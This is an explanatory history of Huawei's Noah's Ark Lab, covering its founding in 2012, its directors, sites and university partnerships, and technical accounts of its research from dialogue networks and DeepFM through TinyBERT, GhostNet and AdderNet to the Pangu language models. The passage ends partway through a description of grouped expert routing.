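# Huawei Noah's Ark Lab: history, mission and research since 2012

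## How the lab was founded, who has led it and where it works

Noah's Ark Lab is Huawei's artificial intelligence (AI) research laboratory. Huawei, a Chinese company based in Shenzhen, makes telecommunications equipment, smartphones and computer chips. It opened the lab in Hong Kong in 2012, at first largely to research data mining, the search for useful patterns in large amounts of data. The lab has since spread to mainland China, Europe and Canada, and its best-known work is now on Pangu, Huawei's family of large AI models.

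The lab is part of the 2012 Laboratories, Huawei's central research organisation. TMTPost's *An Age Of Ambition*, a 2016 survey of Chinese AI companies, describes that organisation's research as looking five to ten years ahead and lists several sister labs, most named after scientists, such as Shannon, Gauss, Euler and Turing. It was not always clear from outside how the labs divided their work. Noah's Ark Lab was working on images, but the Huawei professor who gave a keynote on computer vision in Shanghai in September 2016 spoke for a Shannon laboratory, according to *Huawei Shares Insights on Challenges for Computer Vision at RACV2016* (Huawei, 2016).

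The number 2012 comes from the 2009 disaster movie *2012*, in which people build huge arks to survive a global catastrophe. TMTPost repeated a story that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, chose the name after watching the film because he believed Huawei should build its own ark against a coming flood of information. City News Service's *Huawei flexes its muscles* (2019), a report on a press tour of the research site, attributed a slightly different idea to Ren, that Huawei itself was the ark of a digital world, connecting everyone and everything. Both accounts are second-hand and explain the name of the parent organisation, from which the lab's own name presumably follows.

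Much of the lab's research concerns neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. To set them during training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this an enormous number of times. A language network reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first, general stage of its training, called pre-training, it works through a very large body of text, typically predicting each token from the ones before it, and learns grammar and a good deal of factual knowledge. Shorter rounds of training then adapt it to particular tasks, such as answering questions.

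### The founding mandate

None of that vocabulary appeared when Huawei began to hire. Its recruitment notice of May 2012, *Job Opportunities at New Research Lab in Hong Kong*, gave the lab a mandate to do "world-leading research" in nine areas:

- human-computer interaction
- information retrieval (the science behind search engines), extraction and processing
- knowledge discovery from large and streaming data
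- large-scale data mining and graph algorithms
- the theory and algorithms of machine learning and data mining
- "mobile intelligence", meaning data mining and AI applied to mobile data
- natural language processing
- recommendation systems
- social media and social networks

Most of the list concerns making use of the data that phones, networks and their users generate, as one would expect from a company that sold phones and networks. According to the notice, the lab wanted people with doctorates, used English as its working language, and expected recruits to conduct their own research and coordinate joint research with universities around the world.

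A shorter list soon appeared in *Research Positions Available at Noah's Ark Lab of Huawei Technologies* (Hang Li, 2014), a notice to a mailing list for language researchers. It named only five areas: information retrieval, natural language processing, data mining, machine learning and artificial intelligence. Recommendation was no longer listed separately, but the work continued, and in November 2015 a researcher from the lab lectured on the recommendation engine it had built for Huawei's app store.

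By 2015, the lab's stated mission was to make "significant contributions to both the company and society" through innovation in data mining, artificial intelligence and related fields. The 2012 notice had mentioned only research standing. The newer statement appeared in a talk announcement from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, *Recent Advances in Research at Noah's Ark Lab* (2015). The National University of Singapore's *Recent Advances of Research at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab* (2015) included the same sentence seven months later, so the wording very likely came from the lab.

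Later descriptions of the lab give more emphasis to AI and less to data mining. Huawei's October 2016 press release on a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley listed AI first and data mining last. It included smartphones, telecom networks and cloud services among the products that used the lab's work. In January 2019 Zhao Qian, then director of the Shenzhen branch, gave City News Service a list that included computer vision, intelligent communications and decision-making, none of which had a heading in 2012. The list still included language processing and search. None of these lists, including the one from 2012, mentions the safety of AI systems.

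### Founders and directors

Accounts of the lab's beginnings differ, mostly because two men, Qiang Yang and Hang Li, held senior posts there in the early years. The better evidence favours Yang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) who specialised in transfer learning, the reuse of a model trained for one situation in another. An HKUST announcement about a different laboratory, which Yang was to lead with the messaging service WeChat, says he set up the Huawei lab in 2012 (HKUST, 2015). A university has some interest in crediting its own professor, but Huawei's *Dr. Qiang YANG Honoured the 1st AAAI Fellowship among Chinese Scientists Worldwide* (2013) also calls him head of the lab in September 2013. World Economic Forum's *Yang Qiang* says he became head in 2012, and TMTPost, reporting from a 2016 conference, called Yang the first director and Li the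 second.

Short biographies of Li, a specialist in search and language processing who had worked at Microsoft Research Asia since 2001, give a different account. Tsinghua AIR's *Hang Li*, a page of the university institute where he now holds a visiting chair, lists him as "Chief Scientist and Director" of the lab from 2012 to 2017. The Org's *Hang Li*, on a site of professional profiles, narrows this to September 2012 to September 2017. Read literally, those dates would make Li director when Huawei's own press release had Yang in charge. The September start would also fall four months after the lab had begun recruiting. The simplest explanation is that Li came as chief scientist and became director later, and that the biographies combine the two jobs. Li's own homepage gives neither title, only that he worked at the lab between 2012 and 2017.

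Baofeng Zhang, the lab's vice director in 2015, is a third possible founder. The Singapore talk's biography of him describes him as the lab's "founder and co-leader". He had spent more than 16 years in the telecom industry and managed research in information technology. He may well have done the organising inside Huawei while Yang brought the scientific standing and the university connection, but this is a guess. Yang can fairly be called the founding director, and Zhang may have been a co-founder.

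Li took over as director between 26 September 2013, when Huawei still described Yang as head, and 22 April 2015, when Li spoke at the Chinese University of Hong Kong as director. He signed a job notice in June 2014 without a title, so it does not show whether he was director by then.

Under Li, the lab acquired a Shenzhen site and moved closer to Huawei's products. At the 2015 talks its researchers presented work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for language, a system called VENUS for mining very large graphs, and analysis of telecom data for network maintenance and customer management. Li told the 2016 conference that the lab had contributed to products for all three of Huawei's main business groups, including a smart voice assistant for consumers. In a lecture at a workshop that Huawei ran with the French mathematics institute IHES, he grouped the lab's achievements the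 same way, under better networks, better enterprise management and better mobile devices. It is hard to know how much of this change was Li's decision. A telecom company's lab would probably have moved closer to products under anyone, but the move towards neural networks for language matched Li's own field.

His last day was 15 September 2017. *Director of Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab Resigns to Join Fast-Growing News Aggregator* (Liao, 2017) relayed a Chinese report that he was leaving for Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. Tsinghua's biography confirms that he joined ByteDance that year and later directed its AI lab.

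Yao Jun is the next director who can be identified with any confidence. Tech Edition's *Huawei's leadership change at Noah's Ark Lab signals rising AI competition* (2025), which drew on the Chinese outlet Leiphone, identified Yao as the outgoing head when Wang Yunhe took over. The article did not give the date of Yao's appointment, and someone else may have led the lab between Li and Yao. Huawei had not commented publicly on the change.

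Wang's career is much better documented. Born in 1991, he joined the lab as an intern in 2017 while a doctoral student at Peking University, became an employee in 2018 and became known for work on smaller neural networks that need less computation. The financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) reports in *华为90后“盘古少帅”王云鹤开启创业，新公司天使轮估值达1亿美元* that he was appointed director in March 2025 and that he took full responsibility for developing the Pangu models. His two roles suggest how far the lab had moved since 2012, from a research unit with nine fields of interest to one whose director was mainly responsible for a single family of models.

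He held the post for a year. On 28 March 2026 Wang confirmed on social media that he had left Huawei. Securities Times reported a common industry view that he left because of disagreements over technical direction and his own career plans, but it named no one who held that view. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* linked his departure to the previous year's dispute over whether one Pangu model was original, but offered no evidence that the dispute caused it. Huawei had also changed who oversaw AI above the lab, putting the senior executive Richard Yu in charge of company-wide AI strategy in September 2025. *Huawei Entrusts Richard Yu With Another Executive Role to Oversee AI Strategy* (Li Na, 2025) reported the appointment from an internal letter.

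Wang's new company, Jiyuan Lvdong, registered in Shanghai on 8 April and works on AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Han Kai, a principal researcher who left the lab within weeks of Wang, joined him as chief technology officer. Investors had valued the firm at 100 million US dollars by June, according to Li Na (2026), in *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*. Huawei had not announced a replacement when Wang left, according to the news aggregator Particle, in *Huawei Noah's Ark Lab Director and Pangu AI Lead Wang Yunhe Resigns*, and no successor appears to have been named publicly as of December 2026.

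### Sites and staff

For its first two years, the lab described itself as a Hong Kong institution, as in Li's notice of June 2014. The CUHK announcement of April 2015 gave its location as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, so Shenzhen was added to its public description at some point in those ten months. The lab had expanded to Beijing by 2017 at the latest, since Wang joined it that year as the first intern of Huawei's Beijing department.

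It is harder to tell when the lab began working in London. An undated job notice by Zhenguo Li, a machine learning researcher who directs the AI Theory Lab within Noah's Ark Lab, lists London with Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Beijing. The notice refers to the NeurIPS conference as NIPS, the short name it used until late 2018. This suggests that Huawei was recruiting for the lab in London by then, though many researchers kept using the old name. The evidence for Edmonton and Paris is weaker. LabIndex, an unofficial directory with news items as late as May 2026, lists offices in both cities, as well as in London and Shanghai. TMTPost reported in 2016 that Huawei already ran basic research institutes in Europe and Canada, so the lab may have moved into existing premises there.

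The only staff figure for the whole lab dates from January 2019, when Huawei first opened its research labs to journalists and City News Service reported more than 300 scientists in 12 cities. That is an average of about 25 per city, and as Hong Kong and Shenzhen were the oldest sites, some of the others must have been small. According to Huawei's recruitment page for its Hong Kong Research Center, the centre grew from 100 staff in 2019 to over 700 in 2025, but it also works on semiconductors and software engineering, and the lab's share of the total is unknown.

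The lab divided subjects only loosely between cities. Zhenguo Li's group recruited in four cities at once for the same kind of fundamental research, and HKUST's *Zhenguo LI* lists his current interests as generative AI, with applications from self-driving cars to mathematical reasoning. In 2019, the lab showed visitors in Shenzhen a car that parked itself and a system that adjusts wireless networks to save power. The system had cut one province's consumption by 8 million kilowatt-hours a year. By 2023, the lab's work in Hong Kong included robotics. A researcher's announcement from August of that year, *I will join Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (Hong Kong)* (2023), places the lab in the Hong Kong Science Park and describes a plan to combine large language models with robots that act in the physical world.

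### Universities

The lab grew out of Huawei's existing ties with universities. Huawei and HKUST had run a joint laboratory for communications and networking since April 2009, and the HKUST-Huawei Joint Laboratory describes itself as Huawei's first research and development lab in Hong Kong. Noah's Ark Lab then hired its first director from HKUST. Hang Li held adjunct chairs at Peking and Nanjing universities while he ran the lab, and Zhenguo Li is an adjunct professor at HKUST.

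The lab's most prominent partnership abroad, with the University of California, Berkeley, began on 11 October 2016. In *Huawei and UC Berkeley Announce Strategic Partnership into Basic AI Research*, Huawei (2016) promised the university 1 million US dollars for work on deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), machine learning in general, language processing and computer vision. The lab's partner there was the newly founded Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, which had more than two dozen faculty members and over a hundred graduate students. The money was modest for a group of that size, and the announcement named no specific projects and gave no end date. The Berkeley lab's wider themes included "human-compatible AI", research on systems that serve human aims, but this was not among the subjects listed for Huawei's funding.

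By the time of the 2019 press tour, some Western governments were resisting Huawei's network equipment on security grounds, and the company's chief financial officer was on bail in Canada, facing a US extradition request. Later that year, shortly after the US government restricted Huawei's business, the company started a recruitment programme, "genius youth", that offered high salaries to exceptional young engineers. Tech Edition saw the choice of Wang, who had joined the lab straight from a Chinese doctorate, as part of the same effort to develop young talent.

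## Dialogue, recommendation and smaller neural networks

Before Pangu became the lab's main work, its researchers built much smaller neural networks, each for a particular job. During Hang Li's years at the lab, they built one that answered social media posts (2015) and one that predicted clicks in an app store (2017), continuing the lab's early interest in language and user data. Three more methods appeared between September and December 2019. By then the most accurate networks were too large and slow for a phone, and the lab's researchers, including its later director Wang Yunhe, were trying to get similar accuracy with less computation.

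### Replying to a post

Earlier programs for answering short messages either searched a collection of old replies for one that fit, or treated the reply as a "translation" of the message. In *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, Shang, Lu and Li (2015) trained a network to write a new reply word by word. For training examples, they collected hundreds of millions of posts with replies from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They removed advertisements and trivial replies such as "wow", and kept at most the first 30 replies to each post. This left about 4.4 million post-reply pairs from some 220,000 posts.

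The network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the post one word at a time and after each word updates a list of 1,000 numbers that represents what it has read so far. The decoder then writes the reply. At each step it calculates a probability for every word in a vocabulary of 40,000, given the encoded post and the words it has already produced. Training adjusts both parts to make the replies that people wrote more probable.

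One version of the network gave the decoder only the encoder's final list of numbers, as a summary of the whole post. Another used attention, which calculated a new weighted mix of the lists from every position in the post for each word of the reply, so that each word could draw on different parts of the post. The best version combined the two. Each version took about two weeks to train on a single graphics processing unit (GPU).

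Shang and colleagues could not score the results automatically, because a post has far too many good replies to list. They therefore asked five people, each with at least three years' experience of Weibo, to rate shuffled replies to 110 new posts. A "suitable" reply had to be natural and appropriate, while a "neutral" one was generic or fitted only in a particular situation. One test post was a complaint that there were always eight players in Italy's penalty area. The reply "Italian food is absolutely delicious" counted as unsuitable, and "Unbelievable!" as neutral.

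| Method | Suitable | Neutral | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Responding Machine, combined version | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% |
| Search for an existing reply | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Statistical translation | 5.6% | 20.0% | 74.4% |

According to the paper's summary, over 75% of the network's replies were appropriate, but this figure includes replies rated neutral. Without them, it was less than 40%. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, though the network's lead over the search method was statistically significant. The search method sometimes returned a reply addressed to the wrong person. The network mostly avoided this because its replies were vague and rarely mentioned names or other details.

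Its more basic limit was that it handled a single post and a single reply, with no memory of anything earlier. By 2017 other researchers were training dialogue systems for the success of a whole conversation, according to *Neural Matching Models for Question Retrieval and Next Question Prediction in Conversation* (2017). The design was eventually replaced by the Transformer, a network that keeps attention but doesn't have to read a text one word at a time. Large Transformers with general pre-training can follow a long conversation, and the lab's later language models are of this kind.

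### Predicting clicks in an app store

An app store can choose which apps to show each user by ranking them by the probability of a click. Combinations of features often help predict clicks. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2017) noticed in *DeepFM* that people downloaded food-delivery apps at mealtimes, a combination of app type and hour, and that teenage boys liked shooting games, a combination of app type, age and sex. Engineers can write a few such rules by hand, but there are far too many possible combinations to cover this way.

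DeepFM calculates two scores from the same record of user, app and situation, and adds them:

ŷ = sigmoid(y_FM + y_DNN)

Here ŷ is the predicted probability of a click, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first score, y_FM, comes from a factorization machine, an older method that adds up a weight for each feature and a term for each pair of features. The second, y_DNN, comes from a deep neural network, which can learn larger and less obvious combinations of features.

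Both halves use the same embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that each stand for one feature, such as "food delivery" or "noon". To score a pair of features, the factorization machine multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Since every record containing "noon" helps set the embedding for "noon", the method can make a reasonable estimate even for a pair that never occurred together in the training data. The deep network takes the same embeddings as input, and training adjusts them for both halves at once. Google's Wide & Deep, an earlier model with a similar division, needed engineers to choose feature combinations by hand for its simpler half.

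Guo and colleagues tested DeepFM on about one billion records from the games section of an app store, training on seven days of data and predicting the eighth. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. DeepFM scored 0.8715, compared with 0.8683 for the best competing model and 0.8640 for logistic regression, which only weighs features one by one. These differences are small, but an app store makes a huge number of such predictions.

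The 2017 paper anonymized the store as "Company*". A longer version, *DeepFM* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2018), named Huawei App Market as the site of a live test. The model raised the click-through rate there by more than 10% over a well-engineered logistic regression. The live test is better evidence of practical value than the AUC scores, but logistic regression was the weakest model in the 2017 comparison, so any good deep model might have produced much of the gain.

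Later click models made more use of each user's history than DeepFM did. Alibaba's Deep Interest Network, for example, gives more weight to past actions that are relevant to the item being considered, whereas DeepFM represents a user's history the same way for every candidate app.

### Distilling a language model

By 2019 the main problem in language processing was the size of the models. Google's BERT, a Transformer for understanding text, did well on many tasks after brief extra training for each. Its standard version had 12 layers and 109 million parameters, which made it slow on a phone. *TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reduced it by distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one.

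The simplest kind of distillation imitates only the large model's answers. Jiao and colleagues made the small model imitate its internal workings as well. Their main version of TinyBERT has four layers, which they matched to BERT's layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. It copies four things:

- the embeddings of the tokens at the input
- the attention scores in the matched layers, which set how strongly each token draws on every other
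- the hidden states, meaning the numbers that each matched layer outputs for each token
- the final predictions, including how BERT scores the wrong answers

For the first three, training reduces the average squared difference between the two models' numbers. TinyBERT represents a token with 312 numbers and BERT uses 768, so an extra matrix, also learned in training, converts TinyBERT's embeddings and hidden states to 768 numbers before they are compared.

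TinyBERT is trained in two stages. In the first, general stage, both models process English Wikipedia, about 2.5 billion words, and TinyBERT is trained to match BERT's internal numbers but not its predictions. The second stage prepares TinyBERT for one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using a BERT that has already had extra training on that task. Jiao and colleagues expanded the task's training data by making up to 20 variants of each example, swapping words for plausible substitutes. On this larger set, TinyBERT is trained to match the internal numbers first and then the predictions.

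The resulting four-layer model had 14.5 million parameters, 7.5 times fewer than BERT, and ran 9.4 times faster. On GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, it averaged 77.0 against BERT's 79.5. A BERT of the same size with ordinary training averaged only 70.2, so distillation added nearly seven points. A six-layer version averaged 79.4, almost equal to BERT, but was only twice as fast. The four-layer model fell furthest behind BERT on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where it scored 44.1 against 52.8. The speed figures come from a data-centre GPU, although the paper's stated purpose was to run such models on phones.

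Jiao and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On a smaller set of tests, the average fell from 75.6 to 56.3 when TinyBERT copied neither attention scores nor hidden states. They attributed the drop to poor initialization, because the middle layers had nothing to imitate in the general stage. Leaving out the general stage reduced the average to 72.5, and leaving out the task-specific stage reduced it to 68.5.

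This performance required a separate TinyBERT for every task. Large generative models can do many tasks from written instructions, which removed most of the need for such specialised copies. Distillation, the technique used to make TinyBERT, has remained useful for much longer than the model. For example, *Align-KD* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to improve small models that handle both pictures and text on mobile devices.

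### Cheaper image recognition

Distillation starts from a trained large model. In late 2019 the lab also published two designs for image-recognition networks intended to need little computing power from the start.

Most image networks of the time relied on convolution, in which a small grid of numbers called a filter slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the picture values underneath and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. A layer may have hundreds of filters, each producing one map, and these maps become the input channels of the next layer.

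Han, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *GhostNet*, observed that many maps in a trained network look like near copies of one another. It seemed wasteful to calculate each of them in full. Their replacement for a convolution layer, the Ghost module, works as follows:

1. An ordinary convolution, which combines all the input channels, produces only 1/s of the maps the layer needs.
2. Cheap operations, in practice small filters that each work on a single map, turn these originals into the remaining "ghost" maps.
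3. The module joins originals and ghosts, so the next layer receives the usual number of maps.

If c is the number of input channels, the module cuts computation by a factor of about s·c/(s+c−1). With s = 2 and c = 64, the factor is 128/65, or about 1.97. It approaches s when there are many channels, because the cheap operations then add almost no computation by comparison. The formula assumes that both steps use filters of similar size. In the finished GhostNet, the ordinary convolution uses 1×1 filters and the cheap operations use 3×3 filters, so the factor for the same layer is 128/73, or only about 1.75.

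The loss of accuracy was small. Han and colleagues put the module into ResNet-50, a widely used network, and tested it on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With s = 2, the network shrank from 25.6 to 13.0 million parameters and its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 75.0%. With s = 4, it had 6.5 million parameters and reached 74.1%.

The researchers also built GhostNet, a complete network for phones, and compared it with Google's MobileNetV3. The largest GhostNet reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.2% for MobileNetV3, with nearly the same amount of arithmetic but more parameters (7.3 million against 5.4 million). On a phone, a GhostNet with 75.0% accuracy took 40 milliseconds per picture, while a MobileNetV3 of similar accuracy took about 45. The gain is modest, but measured time is more convincing than a count of operations because it includes everything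 else that slows a program down.

Half the maps in GhostNet come from 1×1 filters, which process one position at a time and so cannot detect a shape. To address this, *GhostNetV2* (2022) added a form of attention that connects distant parts of the picture. Another follow-up, *GhostNets on Heterogeneous Devices via Cheap Operations* (2022), presented the original module as the version for ordinary processors. Transformers replaced convolution in much of image recognition.

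AdderNet was a more radical proposal, because it changed the arithmetic itself. Multiplying two numbers takes a larger circuit and more energy than adding them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *AdderNet*, therefore replaced the products in a convolution with absolute differences:

Y = −Σ |X − F|

X stands for the picture values, F for the filter's numbers and Σ for the sum over all positions in the filter. Convolution and the adder version both measure how well the picture fits the filter. In the adder version, a perfect match gives 0 and a worse match gives a more negative number. For example, if the picture values are 3 and 5 and the filter's numbers are 2 and 5, convolution gives 3·2 + 5·5 = 31, while the adder version gives −(1 + 0) = −1.

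Such a network is hard to train. Training relies on gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. The gradient of an absolute difference is only +1, 0 or −1, so it gives a direction but no size. Chen and colleagues used the plain difference X − F instead. The gradients were also far smaller than in an ordinary network, so the team adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each layer. In a test on handwritten digits, the network reached 99.4% accuracy with both changes, the same as ordinary convolution, and 29.3% with neither.

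A ResNet-50 made of adder layers reached 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary version. It replaced 3.9 billion multiplications and as many additions with 7.7 billion additions. The steps that rescale each layer's output still used some multiplication, but this was a tiny share of the computation.

GPUs have circuits and software that make multiplication very fast, so a network that avoids multiplication gains nothing on them. Chen and colleagues did not compare running times, because optimised GPU code for their operation did not exist. Huawei Noah's Ark Lab warned users of its published AdderNet code that training and running the network were slow for this reason. The energy saving also depends on how a chip stores numbers. *ShiftAddNet* (2020) reports that addition's energy advantage over multiplication on a reprogrammable chip is up to 31 times in fixed-point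 format, but only 4.1 times in floating-point, the format of the original AdderNet.

Members of the lab answered the objection by building suitable hardware. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *AdderNet and Its Minimalist Hardware Design for Energy-Efficient Artificial Intelligence*, put a fixed-point version on a reprogrammable chip. They reported that it used 48% to 78% less power than an ordinary network with the same circuit layout and ran 16% faster. The power saving was smaller than the energy needed for a single addition would suggest, partly because each absolute difference needs two adders and partly because a chip does more than arithmetic. They left the chip's ready-made multipliers unused when comparing circuit area. This is a fair way to compare the arithmetic, but an engineer who buys a standard chip has already paid for the multipliers. *Winograd Algorithm for AdderNet*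 (2021) roughly halved the energy AdderNet used for one test layer.

AdderNet therefore makes sense mainly when designing a new chip. Most developers have taken the easier route of quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits so that multiplying them uses less energy. Wang and colleagues estimated that low-bit and shift-based networks could save roughly 50% to 90% of the energy, though with some loss of accuracy. Networks without multiplication remain a small field of hardware research. *HaShiFlex* (2025), which presents a chip design that uses shifts of binary digits, discusses AdderNet as a predecessor.

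Huawei nonetheless gave the adder network one of its "Top Ten Inventions" awards. News reports disagree on whether AdderNet or GhostNet won, but Huawei's *Broadening the Innovation Landscape* (2022) lists the adder network first among the 2021 winners and does not include GhostNet. There were 11 winners that year because of a tied vote. Huawei credited the invention with cutting computing power and circuit area by 70%, and said that derived technologies "can be widely used" in devices, cars and telecom networks. It described another winner, a circuit for floating-point arithmetic, as already part of its Ascend AI chips. It did not say this about the adder network, so the award is not evidence that any product used it.

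### Open code and a model on a phone

Huawei Noah's Ark Lab released its code for TinyBERT, GhostNet and AdderNet, which allowed others to check the results and reuse the methods. In July 2026 the lab had 23 public code repositories on GitHub. GhostNet is in Efficient-AI-Backbones, a repository for efficient image networks. TinyBERT is in *Pretrained Language Model*, which also contains a Chinese language model named NEZHA, a generator of classical Chinese poetry and an early Pangu model. Efficient-Computing contains other methods for reducing computation, and HEBO is a library for finding good settings for a system in few trials.

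Interest in small models continued after large ones became dominant. In *A survey on edge multimodal large models*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2026) give faster responses and the privacy of personal data as two reasons for running a model on or near the user's device. According to Wang Yunhe, Huawei used distillation, pruning and quantization together to put a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its Mate 70 phone in 2024.

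Pruning deletes parameters, or whole filters, that contribute little to the output. Used alone, it can noticeably reduce accuracy. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, one pruned ResNet-50 kept about two thirds of its parameters and lost three points of accuracy. Quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits, often reduces accuracy less. Wang and colleagues stored an 18-layer AdderNet in 8 bits per number without lowering its main accuracy score of 68.8%. With 5 bits, it scored 65.5%.

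Quantization matters on a phone mostly because it saves memory. At 16 bits each, 1.5 billion parameters take up 3 gigabytes, on top of the memory used by everything else the phone is running. At 8 bits they need half as much, and at 4 bits a quarter. Even so, the Mate 70 model had about a hundred times as many parameters as the four-layer TinyBERT of five years earlier.

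## Training the Pangu language models on Huawei's own chips

Huawei trains Pangu on Ascend, its own line of AI processors, while most developers use processors from the American company Nvidia. A single data-centre chip has too little memory to train a large language model, so developers spread the training over hundreds or thousands of chips.

Huawei has had little choice but to train the Pangu models on its own chips. In 2019 the US government required American companies to get a licence before selling technology to Huawei. In 2020 it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools, and in 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Huawei could no longer count on buying Nvidia's best processors, and it also had more difficulty getting its own designs manufactured.

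Huawei also sells Ascend chips, and buyers will want proof that the chips can train a good model. Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei Cloud, offered Pangu as that proof at a conference in June 2025. He said Pangu "can only be trained on Ascend's software and hardware", so its high benchmark rankings showed that the chips worked (*Huawei Cloud upgrades LLMs with Pangu Models 5.5*, 2025). This gives Huawei a strong commercial reason to present Pangu as both good and entirely home-made.

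### From 200 billion parameters to a trillion

The first large Pangu language model, PanGu-α, appeared in April 2021. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained three versions on Chinese text, the largest with 207 billion parameters. Storing the largest version took about 750 gigabytes of memory, while a single AI processor had 30 to 40. The team divided the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers and split each stage's calculations among eight chips, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. Sixteen copies, each training on different text, filled a cluster of 2,048 Ascend 910 processors. Midway through training, the team gave up half the cluster for other experiments.

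There is little evidence that the largest version performed well. Zeng and colleagues published scores on language tasks only for the two smaller models, with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. For the largest, they gave samples of its writing and a measure of how well it predicted unseen text, on which it beat the other two. The largest model's error was still falling when training stopped, and they described all three models as under-trained.

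PanGu-α was a joint project. The acknowledgements in its paper list Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's Central Software Institute, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen. Noah's Ark Lab's role is much clearer in the March 2023 successor, *PanGu-Σ*, since 14 of the paper's 17 authors gave the lab as their affiliation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained this model, which has 1.085 trillion parameters, on only 512 chips, a quarter of the number used for PanGu-α.

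They could do this because PanGu-Σ is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" Transformer, every token uses every parameter. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part with many versions of it, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts takes more memory but hardly any more arithmetic per token. The parameters that a single token uses are called the active parameters.

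PanGu-Σ had 640 experts in each of the top 8 of its 40 layers. Each expert consisted mainly of two 5,120 × 20,480 matrices, or about 210 million parameters. Together, the experts had about 1.07 trillion parameters (640 × 8 × 210 million), almost the whole model. Each token used only one expert in each of these layers, so the active parameters stayed at roughly 13 billion, the size of the middle PanGu-α model. Ren and colleagues started from that model and copied its feed-forward parts into the experts.

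Most mixtures of experts have a router, a small trained component that picks experts for each token. PanGu-Σ used a fixed table instead. The subject or language of the text determined a group of 16 experts, and each vocabulary entry was randomly assigned to one of them before training. This spread the work fairly evenly and needed no training. It also meant that a word went to the same expert regardless of the words around it, which a trained router can avoid.

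Memory was still a problem because training also stores a gradient and running averages of past gradients for each parameter, about 16 terabytes in all for a trillion parameters. The team moved the running averages to the servers' CPUs and updated only the experts that a given batch of text had used, which made training 6.3 times faster. The run took about 100 days and covered 329 billion tokens. Without task-specific training, PanGu-Σ averaged 64.6 on 16 Chinese tests, compared with 60.7 for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a dense model with 260 billion parameters.

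### Pangu Ultra

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens, forty times as many as for PanGu-Σ, using 8,192 Ascend chips. They returned to a dense design, with 135 billion parameters in 94 layers.

Very deep networks are prone to loss spikes, sudden jumps in error that can permanently damage a model. Each layer adds its output to the numbers that represent a token, and over 94 layers these additions can grow out of control. Yin and colleagues rescaled the numbers before and after each part of a layer. They set the initial size of each contribution to c/√L, where L is the number of layers and c is a constant. For attention, c was 0.283, which gives an initial size of about 0.03. The full run had no loss spikes. In a trial with a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model, the change also raised the average score on English tests from 0.42 to 0.45.

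The team also reduced the time chips spent idle. When different chips hold different layers, some have to wait for others to finish, and this waiting initially took up 30% of the time. Dividing the layers into smaller pieces reduced it to 7%. After further improvements, the cluster did arithmetic at over 52% of its theoretical maximum rate.

Yin and colleagues reported that Pangu Ultra roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, scoring 80.8% against 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Huawei's comparisons with rivals need some caution. On a reading test called RACE-High, Yin and colleagues reported 97.0 for Pangu Ultra and 50.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In its next paper, a month later, Huawei reported 93.0 for the smaller 32-billion version of Qwen2.5 on the same test, so the earlier Qwen score was probably due to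 a fault in the testing.

The 2025 papers credit only Huawei's "Pangu Team" as author, so the lab's exact share of the work is unclear. Many of the individual contributors they list have ties to the lab, however. Yin Yichun, listed first for Pangu Ultra, had worked on TinyBERT, and Wang Yunhe, listed last among the core contributors, was by then the lab's director.

### Grouped experts

In May 2025 the team returned to mixtures of experts. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, 16.5 billion of them active, trained on 13 trillion tokens using about 4,000 Ascend chips. The core contributors included Han Kai, who had worked on GhostNet, and Chen Hanting, who had worked on AdderNet. The model's main novelty is in which experts a token may use.

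Each layer has 64 experts, and each token uses eight of them, plus four shared experts that process every token. An ordinary router scores all 64 and selects the eight highest, regardless of which chips hold them. Suppose that eight chips hold eight experts each. If the selection were random, a token's eight experts would fall one to a chip only about 0.4% of the time (8⁸ of the 4.4 billion possible selections). Usually some chips get several experts' work and others get none. The next layer can't begin until every chip finishes, so the busiest chip determines how long the layer takes.

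Grouped routing removes the problem as follows:

1. The designers divide the 64 experts into eight fixed groups of eight.
2. The router scores all 64 experts for the token, as usual.
3. Within each group, it takes only the expert with the highest score.
4. The layer adds up the eight experts' outputs, weighted by their scores, together with the output of the shared experts.

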